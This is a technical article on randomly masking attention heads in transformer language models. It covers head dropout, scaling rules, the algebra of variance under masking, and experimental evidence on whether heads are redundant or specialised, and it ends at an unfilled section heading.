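# Randomly masking attention heads in transformers: effects on computation, and evidence on redundancy and specialisation

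## Attention heads, head masks and dropout

A transformer is a neural network that turns a sequence of items, usually pieces of text, into predictions. Nearly all large language models are transformers. Their layers contain attention heads, components that work in parallel and copy information from one position in the sequence to another. Random head masking sets each head's output to zero with a fixed probability. Engineers do this during training, as a form of dropout, to make a model less dependent on any one head. Researchers also switch off heads in trained models to find out which ones affect performance most. Since 2019, such experiments have repeatedly found that many heads can be removed with little effect on performance, but that removing a few others does serious damage. Researchers still disagree about how to interpret these results.

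### Tokens and the residual stream

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the transformer, used vectors of 512 numbers in its base model. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. Each part computes a change and adds it to the vector it receives.

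Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running total the residual stream. At any depth it is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers (leaving aside a normalisation step that keeps the vectors at a manageable size). This additive design makes head masking possible. If a component contributes zero, the vector keeps the same number of entries and later layers can still process it, though its values differ from what they would otherwise have been.

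The first transformers were translation models, with an encoder that processes the source sentence and a decoder that produces the translation. Much of the early evidence on heads comes from such models, which have three kinds of attention: within the encoder, within the decoder, and from the decoder to the encoder. Many current language models have only a decoder.

### Inside one head

When a model processes the word "it" in "The cat slept because it was tired", a head might copy information about "cat" to the position of "it". The head multiplies the vector at "it" by a learned matrix to get a query, and multiplies the vector at every available position by a second learned matrix to get a key for each position. The dot product of the query with each key is the score for that position. The head divides the scores by the square root of the number of entries in a key, then applies the softmax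 function to turn them into attention weights, which are positive and add up to one.

A third matrix turns each position's vector into a value. The head averages the values using the attention weights, and the average is its result vector, $r$. Finally an output matrix converts $r$ to the width of the residual stream. For position $i$, with $x_j$ as the vector at position $j$ and $A_{ij}$ as the weight that $i$ gives to $j$:

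$$r_i = \sum_j A_{ij} W_V x_j, \qquad \text{head output}_i = W_O r_i$$

Elhage and colleagues point out that an attention head performs two separate operations. The queries and keys determine where information comes from, and the value and output matrices determine what the head copies and in what form it arrives.

### Joining the heads is the same as adding them

The base model of Vaswani and colleagues has eight heads in each attention part, and each head produces a vector of 64 numbers. Their paper describes the last step as joining the eight vectors end to end into one vector of 512 numbers, then multiplying it by one large output matrix. Described this way, the heads seem to be mixed together, and it is not obvious that one could be removed without disturbing the others.

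They do not blend. Elhage and colleagues cut the large matrix into blocks of columns, one block per head, and the product falls apart into a sum:

$$W_O \begin{bmatrix} r^1 \\ r^2 \\ \vdots \\ r^H \end{bmatrix} = W_O^1 r^1 + W_O^2 r^2 + \dots + W_O^H r^H$$

Suppose two heads produce the single numbers 3 and 5, and the output matrix has the columns (1, 2) and (4, 0). Multiplying the joined results by the matrix gives (1×3 + 4×5, 2×3 + 0×5) = (23, 6). The first head contributes (3, 6) and the second (20, 0), which also add up to (23, 6). Without the second head, the layer adds only (3, 6). The joined form is popular because one large multiplication runs faster than several small ones. *Fast Transformer Decoding* (2019) instead gives each head its own output projection and sums the results.

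Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used the sum to define a head mask. Each head gets a variable $\xi_h$ that is either one or zero:

$$\text{attention output} = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \xi_h \, W_O^h r^h$$

When every $\xi_h$ is 1, this is the ordinary model. Setting one of them to 0 removes only that head's term. The other heads in the layer still receive the same input, so their outputs don't change, and any knock-on effects start later in the network. A base translation model has 144 heads (three types of attention, each with six layers of eight heads), so its head mask is a list of 144 zeros and ones. There are about 2 × 10⁴³ such lists, so every experiment on heads tests only a small sample of the possible removals.

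A head mask is different from the "attention mask" in most transformer code, which stops each position from attending to later tokens and applies to all heads alike.

*HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that modern large language models mostly use grouped-query attention, which *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) introduced to speed up text generation. A model has to load the keys and values of all earlier tokens each time it produces a new one, and grouped-query attention reduces the amount to load by letting several query heads share one set. A layer might have 32 query heads in eight groups, with 32 attention patterns but only eight sets of keys and values. The output is still a sum over the query heads, as *TransMLA* (2025) writes it, so the mask works as before. But if one head is zeroed, the other three in its group still use the shared keys and values, which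 go unused only when all four heads are zeroed. Masking one head therefore removes less of the model than it did in the best-known experiments, from 2019, which used models whose heads did not share keys or values.

### Ordinary dropout

Dropout was developed before the transformer, to reduce overfitting. A large network trained on limited data tends to overfit, meaning that it learns patterns in the training examples that don't hold in other data. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) proposed leaving out a random half of the network's hidden units on each training case. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues described the method in full in *Dropout* (2014). For each training example, every unit's output is multiplied by a randomly drawn one or zero. The forward pass and the weight update then use only the remaining "thinned" network. A network with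 $n$ units contains $2^n$ thinned networks that share weights, and training rarely if ever uses any particular one. At test time every unit is present, and the weights are scaled so that each unit's output matches its expected output during training.

The drop rate, $p$, is the probability that a unit goes to zero. (Srivastava and colleagues use the letter for the opposite, the probability that a unit stays, which is a regular source of confusion.)

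Srivastava and colleagues explain the benefit of dropout as a reduction in co-adaptation. Ordinary training adjusts each unit based on what all the others are doing, so a unit may end up correcting the mistakes of a few specific units. Units that depend on each other in this way can fit the training data very well but fail on new data. With dropout, any of the other units may be missing, so each unit has to be useful in combination with many different sets of units. Srivastava and colleagues compare this to conspiracies, arguing that ten plots of five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty people to all play their parts.

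To look for the effect, they trained two networks to reconstruct images of handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. The reconstruction errors were similar. Single units in the network without dropout did not seem to detect anything meaningful, while units in the network with dropout detected edges, strokes and spots. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from looking at pictures of the units' weights. The evidence that dropout improves accuracy is stronger, though the gains vary by field. On newswire articles, dropout lowered the classification error from 31.05% to 29.62%, a much smaller improvement than in vision or speech.

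A network could survive random removals because each part is useful by itself or because it holds spare copies of everything, and the same ambiguity applies to attention heads. Srivastava and colleagues thought copying was a poor solution and expected units to keep learning different things. By contrast, Fan, Grave and Joulin (2019), in *Reducing Transformer Depth on Demand with Structured Dropout*, drop parts of a transformer with the stated aim of inducing redundancy, so that they can cut the model down later.

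### Units, attention weights, heads and layers

The original transformer applied dropout, at a rate of 0.1, to the output of each attention layer and feed-forward block. The heads' contributions have already been added together at that point, so dropping a unit removes a small part of every head's contribution rather than a whole head. Applying dropout inside the heads would hardly change this, because the chance of dropping all 64 units in a head at that rate is 1 in 10⁶⁴. A model trained with ordinary dropout may therefore never run with a head missing during training.

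Lin, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *DropAttention*, drop attention weights instead. Zeroing one weight stops a head from copying from one position to another, and zeroing a whole column of weights hides a position from the head. They then rescale the remaining weights to add up to one, so the head still produces a full-strength average, but over fewer tokens.

Head dropout deletes the head's entire term at every position, whatever its attention weights were. LayerDrop, the method of Fan and colleagues, drops a whole layer, including all its heads and its feed-forward block, and the residual stream passes through unchanged. Fan and colleagues treat these variants as one scheme, in which the designer sorts the network's weights into groups and the mask takes a single value across each group. They preferred dropping layers to dropping heads because heads run in parallel, so leaving some out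 does not shorten the computation much, whereas layers run one after another.

### Three uses of a head mask

Researchers use head masks in three ways, and a result from one does not automatically hold for the others.

In head dropout, the mask changes at random throughout training. *Scheduled DropHead* (Zhou, Ge and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version for text, and *Stochastic Attention Head Removal* (Zhang, Loweimi and colleagues, 2020) introduced one for speech recognition. Both methods rescale the output to make up for the missing heads and keep every head in the final model. Because the model learns its weights while heads are being removed, head dropout can change what the heads learn.

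Ablation means switching off part of a trained model, without retraining, and measuring the effect. Michel and colleagues ablated one head at a time in a translation model and in BERT, a language model with 12 layers of 12 heads. This tests how much the existing model depends on each head. But the model may never have run without that head before, and some of the damage could come from the change being new.

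Pruning removes parts permanently, often with further training afterwards. In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) put a learned gate on each encoder head of a trained translation model and continued training with a penalty on open gates. The surviving encoder heads could adjust as others closed, but Voita and colleagues froze the decoder to keep the lost functions from moving there. An experiment like this shows how few heads are enough once the model has adapted, which may be far fewer than it depended on before. Pruning also saves computing time, which masking does not. When Michel and colleagues deleted half of BERT's heads, it ran up to 17.5% faster on large batches.

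### Redundancy, specialisation and three readings

Many of these experiments measure damage in BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for how closely a machine translation matches reference translations, based on the short word sequences they share. A tenth of a point is very little, but a full point is a real difference. Vaswani and colleagues' big model scored 28.4 from English to German, compared with 27.3 for their base model, and took seven times as long to train.

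A head is redundant if removing it changes little because the rest of the model suffices. Michel and colleagues therefore describe most heads as redundant "given the rest of the model". If two heads do the same job, each counts as redundant on its own, even if removing both would badly harm the model. Whether a head counts as redundant also depends on the test sentences and the score. A head is specialised if it performs an identifiable function whose loss harms particular behaviour. Voita and colleagues, for example, call a head positional if its largest attention weight falls on the same relative position, such as the previous token, at least 90% of the time. This criterion identifies a function, but showing that any behaviour depends on that function requires removing the head. A head can be both specialised and redundant. Voita and colleagues found several heads that seemed to track the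 same grammatical relation, and this might be true of any one of them.

This is why the same experiments have supported three readings. Michel and colleagues emphasise how many heads a model can lose and conclude that most are redundant at test time. Voita and colleagues emphasise the few that remain, whose functions they could often name, and conclude that specialised heads contribute most to the model's performance. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Alleviating the Inequality of Attention Heads for Neural Machine Translation*, attribute the pattern to training. In their account, some heads happen to get more updates early on, the model comes to depend on them, and the rest stay underdeveloped. A curve of BLEU against the number of heads removed fits all three accounts because it measures how far performance falls, not why. A head whose removal does not lower BLEU may be idle, duplicated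 elsewhere, or useful only for sentences missing from the test set, or later parts of the model may compensate for its absence. Telling these cases apart takes experiments that remove heads in combination, vary the inputs, and track how the rest of the model responds.

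## What a random head mask does to a forward pass

A forward pass is one run of an input through all the layers of a model. A random head mask zeroes the outputs of some heads during that run and usually scales up the rest before they are added to the residual stream, which changes the input to every later layer. For the first masked layer, simple algebra gives the exact mean and spread of the effect. For later layers there is no such formula, only bounds and experimental results.

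### Drawing the mask

In stochastic attention head removal, Zhang and colleagues remove each head independently with the same probability, and draw a new mask for each training example, in their case a recorded utterance. DropHead also uses independent draws for each head. In HeadMask, Sun and colleagues instead remove a fixed number of heads, usually 18 of 144, and use one mask for a whole batch. Each head then has a 12.5% chance of removal. Independent draws at that rate would also remove 18 heads on average, but the number would be between about 10 and 26 in most passes.

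Whether a batch shares one mask also affects training. Srivastava and colleagues note that an example contributes zero gradient to any weight it does not use. When each example has its own mask, a head masked for one example can still be trained by the others, whereas a head masked for the whole batch gets no gradient from that step.

More recent models have many more heads. *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models* (Patel, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, has 1,024. If each head is masked with probability 0.1, a pass loses about 102 on average, with a standard deviation of √(1,024 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 9.6. About 95% of passes lose between 83 and 122 heads, so the total is fairly stable, but the number lost in a single layer varies more relative to its average. If the heads sit in 32 layers of 32, a typical pass leaves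 about one layer untouched and masks six or more heads in about three others.

### Two rules for scaling up the remaining heads

If a model trains with some heads missing and later runs with all of them, its attention layers will produce larger outputs than they did in training. Ordinary dropout corrects for this at test time by multiplying the weights by the probability of keeping a unit. *Understanding the Disharmony between Dropout and Batch Normalization by Variance Shift* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes an equivalent correction that is more popular in practice, which scales up the surviving outputs during training and leaves the test-time model unchanged.

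Zhang and colleagues do this for heads. They multiply the output of each head they keep by $1/(1-p)$, so at a drop rate of 0.2 every surviving head counts 1.25 times. *Multi-branch Attentive Transformer* (2020) uses the same factor. DropHead instead counts the survivors in each draw. Zhou and colleagues multiply the layer's output by the number of heads present divided by the number kept. With $m_h$ as the mask entry for head $h$, the two rules are

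$$\frac{1}{1-p}\sum_{h=1}^{H} m_h W_O^h r^h \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{H}{\sum_h m_h}\sum_{h=1}^{H} m_h W_O^h r^h$$

For a layer of four heads and a drop rate of 0.25, they give these factors:

| Heads kept | Probability | Factor 1/(1−p) | Factor in DropHead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31.6% | 1.33 | 1 |
| 3 | 42.2% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 1.33 | 2 |
| 1 | 4.7% | 1.33 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.4% | 1.33 (output is zero) | undefined |

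The fixed factor is correct only on average. When the mask removes no heads, the layer's output is a third too large. DropHead's factor doesn't change the output in that case, but it multiplies a head's output by four when only that head remains, and it divides by zero when none do.

HeadMask's published algorithm does not correct for the missing heads. When an eighth of the heads are masked in training, the attention output averages seven eighths of the full sum, and it rises by about 14% when all the heads are active again.

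In their description of DropHead, Zhou and colleagues call $p$ the dropout rate, but their formula draws each mask entry from a Bernoulli($p$) distribution. A one keeps the head, so the formula as written keeps each head with probability $p$. They may have carried it over from Srivastava and colleagues, who write the same draw but use $p$ for the probability of keeping a unit. In DropHead, $p$ must be the dropout rate, because Zhou and colleagues lower it to zero early in training. If $p$ were the probability of keeping a head, every head would be removed at that point and the scaling factor would be undefined. Copying the formula with their setting of 0.2 would remove four heads in five instead of one in five.

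### When a layer loses all its heads

With the fixed factor, an empty layer causes no numerical problem. Its attention block adds zero, the residual stream carries each position's vector past that block, and the feed-forward block still runs. Zhang and colleagues point out that the layer then becomes a feed-forward layer, which moves no information between positions.

This is a real possibility in their models, which have only four heads in each attention part. At a drop rate of 0.2, each part loses all four with probability 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. The encoder and decoder together have 24 attention parts, so about 4% of utterances pass through at least one part with no heads left. Zhou and colleagues used translation models with 16 or more heads per part, where the chance at the same rate is less than one in 100 billion. DropHead's undefined case is therefore negligible for such models, but a program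 for a model with few heads has to handle it, for example by drawing a new mask.

### The mean and variance of a layer's output

To see what the scaling achieves, pick one direction in the residual stream, such as a direction that makes a particular next word more likely. Let $a_h$ be the distance that head $h$ pushes the vector along it, with a negative number for a push the other way. The mask entry $m_h$ has mean $1-p$ and variance $p(1-p)$. With the fixed factor, the layer's total push is

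$$Y = \frac{1}{1-p}\sum_h m_h a_h$$

Its mean is

$$\mathbb{E}[Y] = \frac{1}{1-p}\sum_h (1-p)\,a_h = \sum_h a_h$$

and, because the draws are independent, the variances of the terms add up:

$$\mathrm{Var}(Y) = \frac{1}{(1-p)^2}\sum_h p(1-p)\,a_h^2 = \frac{p}{1-p}\sum_h a_h^2$$

The mean equals the unmasked layer's output. The variance depends on the squares of the contributions, so two heads whose contributions point in opposite directions cancel out in the mean but both add to the variance.

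Suppose four heads contribute 3, 1, −1 and 1, and the drop rate is 0.25. The mean output is 4. The squares add up to 12 and $p/(1-p)$ is 1/3, so the variance is 4 and the standard deviation is 2, half the mean. If the mask removes only the head that contributes 3, the output falls to 1.33. If it removes only the head that contributes −1, the output rises to 6.67.

The same drop rate can therefore disturb a layer's output mildly or severely, depending on how evenly the heads contribute. At a drop rate of 0.1, the output's standard deviation is about 6% of its mean if 32 heads contribute equally, and 33% if one head supplies the whole output. How evenly the heads contribute can differ between directions in the output, so random masking can disturb one direction much more than another.

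DropHead's rule gives the same mean output as the fixed factor, provided at least one head remains, but a different spread. When all heads contribute equally, the output does not vary, because the factor exactly compensates for the masked heads. When their contributions differ, the output can vary more than under the fixed factor. In the four-head example, its variance is 5.27, excluding the undefined case where no heads remain. If only one head remains, its contribution is multiplied by four, so the output can range from −4 to 12.

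### Whole heads and single units

Dropping heads can disturb a model much more than ordinary dropout at the same rate, because all the units in a head are kept or dropped together. Suppose a head's result vector has 64 units, and unit $j$ contributes $c_j$ in the chosen direction. By the variance formula, dropping units independently gives a variance of $\frac{p}{1-p}\sum_j c_j^2$, while dropping the whole head gives $\frac{p}{1-p}\left(\sum_j c_j\right)^2$.

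If all 64 units contribute the same amount $c$ in a given direction, the sum of squares is $64c^2$ and the square of the sum is $4{,}096c^2$. Masking the whole head therefore produces 64 times the variance of dropping units independently, and eight times the standard deviation, which is the upper limit for a head with 64 units. If half of the units contribute $c$ and the other half $-c$, removing the head changes nothing in that direction, while dropping single units still adds noise. If the signs are random, the two methods produce the same variance on average.

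The difference between masking a whole head and masking scattered units tends to be large in directions where the head has a strong effect. A head can have a strong effect in a direction only if its units mostly contribute with the same sign or a few of them supply most of the effect. In the first case, losing the head is far worse than losing scattered units.

### Normalisation

The model then adds the heads' total to the residual stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the resulting vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. This step follows each addition in the original transformer, according to Fan and colleagues, and comes at the start of each layer in the models that Elhage and colleagues describe. In both designs, the standard deviation depends on all the vector's entries, so removing one head also changes how strongly later layers receive the contributions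 of other components.

Suppose the rest of the residual stream adds up to (1, −1, 1, −1) and one head adds (3, −3, −3, 3). The sum is (4, −4, −2, 2), and normalisation divides it by its standard deviation, 3.16. Without the head, the standard deviation is 1, so normalisation leaves the values unchanged. The rest of the stream therefore reaches the next layer 3.16 times as strongly as it did with the head present. A single head would rarely dominate the stream this much in a deep model, but removing almost any head causes a smaller change of the same kind.

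Batch normalisation, which many image networks use, has a different problem with dropout. It stores the variances measured during training and reuses them at test time. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *Adjusting for Dropout Variance in Batch Normalization and Weight Initialization*, pointed out that dropout can preserve a unit's expected input while changing its variance. For example, if the inputs average zero, keeping half of them and doubling those doubles the variance, so the stored value is too large once dropout stops. Li and colleagues argue that the mismatch can grow from one layer to the next and damage the predictions. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained better image classifiers by measuring the variances again with dropout off. Layer normalisation avoids this mismatch because it computes its statistics afresh for each vector, but the later layers still learned from noisier inputs than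 they receive at test time.

### Why the average does not carry through

Scaling makes the average of the masked outputs equal to the unmasked output in the first masked layer. The equality may not hold after later layers, because they do more than multiply by fixed matrices and add constants. The feed-forward blocks of the original transformer contain units that output zero until their input passes a threshold. Attention multiplies queries by keys, both of which the mask may have changed, and puts the scores through a softmax.

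A single threshold can break the equality. For example, suppose a unit receives the output of the four-head example and outputs the amount by which it exceeds 4, or zero otherwise. Without a mask, the input is exactly 4 and the unit outputs zero. With random masks and the fixed factor, the input still averages 4, but it is sometimes 5.33 or 6.67. These higher inputs produce positive outputs, which the lower inputs can't offset because the unit's output is never negative, so the average output is about 0.80.

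Ma, Gao and colleagues (2016), in *Dropout with Expectation-linear Regularization*, studied the difference between the average output over all masks and the output of a single pass with the average mask. For one layer, this difference is zero only under very restrictive conditions, which rule out most nonlinear functions. For a deep network, they derived an upper bound that depends on the mean of the mask multiplied by a limit on how much a layer can amplify a change in its input. If this product is below one, the bound levels off as the network gets deeper. If it equals one, the bound grows in proportion to depth, and if it is above one, the bound grows exponentially. The bound assumes that dropout acts on each layer's whole input, with no residual connection around the layer, so it shows how the difference could build up in a transformer but not how large it is.

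The single unmasked pass usually works well after dropout training. Srivastava and colleagues used it because averaging over all the thinned networks is infeasible. *Pushing the bounds of dropout* (2018) argues that the trained model is best understood as deterministic, and that the random masks only regularise its training. On this view, the unmasked pass is the real prediction and does not need to match an average. But a gap between the unmasked pass and the average can still do harm, since Ma and colleagues improved accuracy on three image benchmarks by penalising it during training.

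All of this work concerns models trained with dropout. The algebra does not guarantee that a model trained without it will make similar predictions, on average, under random masks as it does with no heads masked.

### Paths around the missing heads

Random masking would be much more destructive if information had to pass through a head in every layer. The residual connection lets it skip any of them. Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, make this precise for networks of attention layers without feed-forward blocks. They write the output as a sum over paths, where a path goes through one head in each layer or bypasses the layer. With $L$ layers of $H$ heads, the number of paths through exactly $l$ heads is

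$$\binom{L}{l} H^l$$

A network with 12 layers of 12 heads, the size of BERT, has 13¹² paths, or about 23 trillion, including one that bypasses every layer.

At a drop rate of 0.1, a path through one head in each of the 12 layers keeps all its heads with probability 0.9¹² = 0.28. A path through only three heads stays intact with probability 0.9³ = 0.73, and the path that bypasses every layer is always intact. An intact path may still carry different information than it would without the mask, because its attention weights depend on vectors that other heads, which may be masked, helped to produce.

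The effect of losing long paths depends on how much the model uses them. Dong and colleagues proved that, without residual connections and feed-forward blocks, attention layers make the vectors at all positions nearly identical very quickly as depth increases. They infer that networks with residual connections rely heavily on short paths, which are the most likely to survive a random mask.

Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, tested a similar idea by deleting parts of trained image classifiers. When they removed any one layer from VGG, a network without residual connections, its accuracy fell to chance. In a residual network with 54 modules, removing a single module usually made no noticeable difference, though they had not trained the network with random removal. As they deleted more modules at random, the error rose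 smoothly. With ten modules gone, only one path in 1,024 was left, but the error was around 0.2 on a task with ten classes, where guessing would give 0.9.

Counting paths is therefore a poor way to predict damage. The experiment also makes it less surprising that a transformer can still work without many of its heads. But it is weaker evidence that those heads were redundant, because Veit and colleagues removed modules from image networks, and an attention head may copy information that no other part of a transformer can supply.

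### Masking a finished model without rescaling

In their ablations, Michel and colleagues did not scale up the heads that remained. For a single chosen head this makes sense, because boosting the other 15 in the layer would be a second intervention. (Setting the head's output to zero is also a choice, and some researchers substitute other values.)

When heads are masked at random across a whole model without the correction, the first masked layer's attention output shrinks on average to $1-p$ times its normal size, while the embedding that enters the layer stays at full strength. In the four-head example, the mean is 3 instead of 4 and the variance is 2.25 instead of 4. Some of the damage may therefore come from weaker attention overall rather than from the loss of any particular head.

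The scaling correction can move the layer's output further from its normal value. In the example, the average squared distance from the intact value of 4 is 3.25 without scaling (1 from the lower mean and 2.25 from the variance) and 4 with it. If each of the four heads contributed 1, scaling would instead reduce the distance from 1.75 to 1.33. Scaling helps when the heads' contributions point in the same direction, but when they oppose each other it can amplify the imbalance that the mask creates. Two experiments with the same model and drop rate may therefore report different amounts of damage if only one of them uses scaling.

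At low drop rates, the correction is small and masking does little damage on some measures. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how strongly a model's answers lean towards material in its context. Masking a random 2% to 4% of heads left this tendency essentially unchanged, while masking the same number of selected heads almost eliminated it.

Patel and colleagues found larger effects on some tasks. They masked 25 random heads in Llama 3.1 8B, about 2.4% of the total, by altering the attention scores before the softmax. This differs from setting the heads' outputs to zero, so the formulas above apply only loosely. On two tests that ask the model to find an answer in a passage, its average scores rose slightly, from 31.7 to 33.3 and from 41.8 to 42.8. On multilingual arithmetic problems, its average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 52.0%, and its accuracy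 in Swahili fell from 48.0% to 27.2%. On a multiple-choice reasoning test, it lost 8 points in German. Qwen2.5 7B, which has 784 heads, lost only 1.4 points on the arithmetic problems.

Patel and colleagues call the effect of random masking negligible on average, apart from a few languages with little training data. That is a fair description of Qwen's results, but it understates the effect on Llama. The effect may differ between tasks because the answers differ in length. On the reasoning problems, the model writes out its steps before answering, and each new token depends on earlier ones the masked model produced, so small errors have more chances to build up than when it copies a short answer from a passage.

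## The case that most heads are redundant

Switching off a single head in a trained transformer usually has no measurable effect. Supporters of the redundancy view start from this observation. The strongest version of their case is that a model can also lose a large share of its heads at once, that it makes little difference which ones are removed, and that this is as true of current large language models as it was of the translation models of 2019. Each claim has experimental support, but from different kinds of experiment. The results for randomly chosen heads depend heavily on whether the model was retrained afterwards.

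### Removing one head at a time

Michel and colleagues made the original case with the big version of the 2017 transformer, trained to translate English into French. The model has six layers of 16 heads for each of its three kinds of attention, and it scored 36.05 BLEU on a standard set of news sentences. They switched off the 96 encoder heads one at a time and scored the translations again. Only eight removals changed the score significantly, and four of those raised it. The largest drop was 0.53 points and the largest gain was 0.24.

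A test like this can miss small losses. One removal that lowered BLEU by 0.19 points did not count as significant, so the other 88 heads could each have contributed a little. But the individual scores give no sign of this, since removing an encoder head raised BLEU by about 0.03 on average.

This average effect of removing one head does not reliably predict the effect of removing many. The 96 changes add up to a gain of about 2.6 points, but a model with no encoder heads would surely translate worse, since its encoder could not move information between words.

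Some recent work deliberately looks for such improvements. *Can Capability Enhancement be Localized?* (2026) defines a set of heads as beneficial if zeroing them raises a language model's score on a task. It describes a search for very small sets, typically of three heads, that uses data separate from the test data so that sets aren't chosen because of a lucky test result.

### Keeping one head per layer

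Michel and colleagues then removed all the heads in a layer except one, leaving every other layer intact. They tried each head as the survivor and reported the best score. These are the changes in BLEU for the translation model:

| Attention | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder | −1.31 | −0.16 | +0.12 | −0.15 | +0.02 | −0.36 |
| Encoder to decoder | +0.24 | +0.06 | +0.05 | −0.24 | −1.55 | −13.56 |
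| Decoder | −0.03 | +0.12 | +0.18 | +0.17 | −0.04 | +0.24 |

In most layers, keeping one head instead of 16 lowered the model's score little or not at all. The main exception was the last layer of attention from the decoder to the encoder, where the decoder uses the source sentence for the last time before predicting a word. Keeping only one head there cut the score by more than a third.

Using the same sentences to choose which head to keep and to measure the damage makes the damage look smaller than it is. When Michel and colleagues chose the head on one test set and scored the translation model on another, reducing a layer to that head significantly lowered the score for half of the 18 layers, and the loss for the worst layer grew to 18.89 points. BERT was less affected, losing no more than one percentage point of accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another when any one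 layer was reduced to a single head.

### A gradient-based importance score

Removing heads from several layers at once raises the problem of which ones to remove, because there are far too many combinations to try. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads with an importance score that estimates how much the model's loss depends on each one. (The loss is the error that training tries to reduce.)

The score treats the mask entry $\xi_h$ as a dial that can take any value between one and zero. For a single example $x$, the slope of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ at the normal setting, $\xi_h = 1$, gives a first estimate of the loss with the head removed:

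$$\mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 0) \approx \mathcal{L}(\xi_h = 1) - \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h}$$

The slope is easy to calculate because the layer's output is a sum. Write $o_h$ for the head's output and $z = \sum_h \xi_h o_h$ for the output of the whole layer. Changing $\xi_h$ moves $z$ in the direction $o_h$, so by the chain rule

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial \xi_h} = o_h^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z}$$

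with the products added up over all positions in the text. The importance score is the average size of this slope over many examples:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| o_h^{\top} \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial z} \right|$$

Suppose a head outputs (3, 6) and the gradient of the loss is (0.1, −0.04). The slope is 0.3 − 0.24 = 0.06, so removing the head should lower the loss by about 0.06. If the slope on another example is −0.06, the two average to zero, even though the head matters in both cases. Taking absolute values first gives an average of 0.06, and Michel and colleagues found this step crucial. However, it also means that a head that consistently does harm scores as high as one that consistently helps, so pruning the lowest-ranked heads first tends to keep both.

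One forward and backward pass gives the slopes for every head, whereas measuring single removals takes a separate test run for each head. Michel and colleagues also divided the scores in each layer by their overall size. Pruning heads in the resulting order worked better than pruning them by the measured effect of removing each one alone. But the score is still a local estimate, because it uses the slope with every head present to predict the effect of turning a head off completely, and that slope may be quite different once other heads have been removed.

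### Pruning without retraining

Using this ranking, Michel and colleagues removed 10% of the heads at a time, least important first, without retraining. The translation model could lose about 20% of its heads and BERT about 40% before performance dropped noticeably, and beyond those points it fell sharply. On other tasks BERT could lose more, up to 60% for classifying the sentiment of film reviews and about 50% for judging whether sentences are grammatical.

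In translation, how many heads could be removed depended heavily on the type of attention. Removing more than 60% of the heads that connect the decoder to the encoder made translations drastically worse. With only a fifth of the heads left in either the encoder's or the decoder's self-attention, the model still scored around 30 BLEU, well below its normal 36 but good enough for usable translations.

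These results show that most heads were redundant when removed individually, with all the others in place, which is a narrower claim than people often take from them. The translation model could lose only a minority of its heads together, and Michel and colleagues write that the majority must remain to avoid a collapse.

### Choosing heads at random, then retraining

A model can lose a much larger share of its heads if it is trained further after pruning. In *On the weak link between importance and prunability of attention heads*, Budhraja, Pande and colleagues (2020) pruned randomly chosen heads from BERT and two base translation models, English to Russian and English to German, each with 144 heads. They then trained the translation models for another 30 epochs (passes through the training data) and BERT for 10. Each result is an average over three random selections of heads.

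With 60% of their heads removed, the translation models lost at most 0.15 BLEU. With 75% removed, they lost 0.87 and 0.46 BLEU. Removing half of BERT's heads lowered its accuracy by an average of 0.9 percentage points across four language tasks, though it fell by 1.6 points on one of them, matching questions to passages that answer them. BERT's accuracy fell faster as more heads were removed, and with 90% removed the average loss was 7 points.

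Removing a random quarter of the heads raised the translation scores by 0.50 and 0.24 points. Pruning may have reduced overfitting. Some of the gain may also come from the pruned models' extra training, if the unpruned models did not get the same.

Budhraja and colleagues also tested whether it helps to spare the heads that other researchers consider important. Following Voita and colleagues, they identified the layers where heads seemed to matter most, then compared models that kept more heads in those layers with models that kept fewer. The scores never differed by more than 0.40 BLEU, and neither strategy was consistently better. Location did matter somewhat in BERT, where removing heads from the middle layers did more damage than removing the same number from the top and bottom layers in 14 of 16 comparisons.

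This is the best evidence that it makes little difference which heads are removed. If a model had ten irreplaceable heads, nearly every random draw would have ruined it, because a draw that removes 60% of the heads has only about a 1 in 10,000 chance of keeping all ten.

But the pruned models were retrained for 30 epochs, during which the remaining heads could learn to do what the missing ones had done. In the most extreme case, Budhraja and colleagues left one head in every layer of all three kinds of attention, and their models lost no more than 1.62 BLEU. Michel and colleagues' model, which was not retrained, lost 13.56 points when only its last encoder-to-decoder layer was cut to one head. The two experiments used different models and languages, but a difference this large probably comes mostly from the retraining. Budhraja and colleagues' experiment therefore shows that a model can learn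 to make up for lost heads, which may still have done useful work before they were removed.

Budhraja and colleagues tried to find which heads compensate for pruned ones by measuring how much the weights of BERT's surviving heads changed during training. When they pruned whole layers, the average change in any two layers differed by less than 10%, and they concluded that the remaining heads compensate roughly equally. However, weight change is a crude measure of compensation, because two heads can change by the same amount while only one of them takes over a lost function.

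Models can recover from losing entire layers in a similar way. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues, in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, removed blocks of similar layers from large language models, then "healed" the damage with a small amount of further training. Performance on question-answering tests declined very little until they had removed a large fraction of the layers, up to half.

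### Dropping attention layers from large language models

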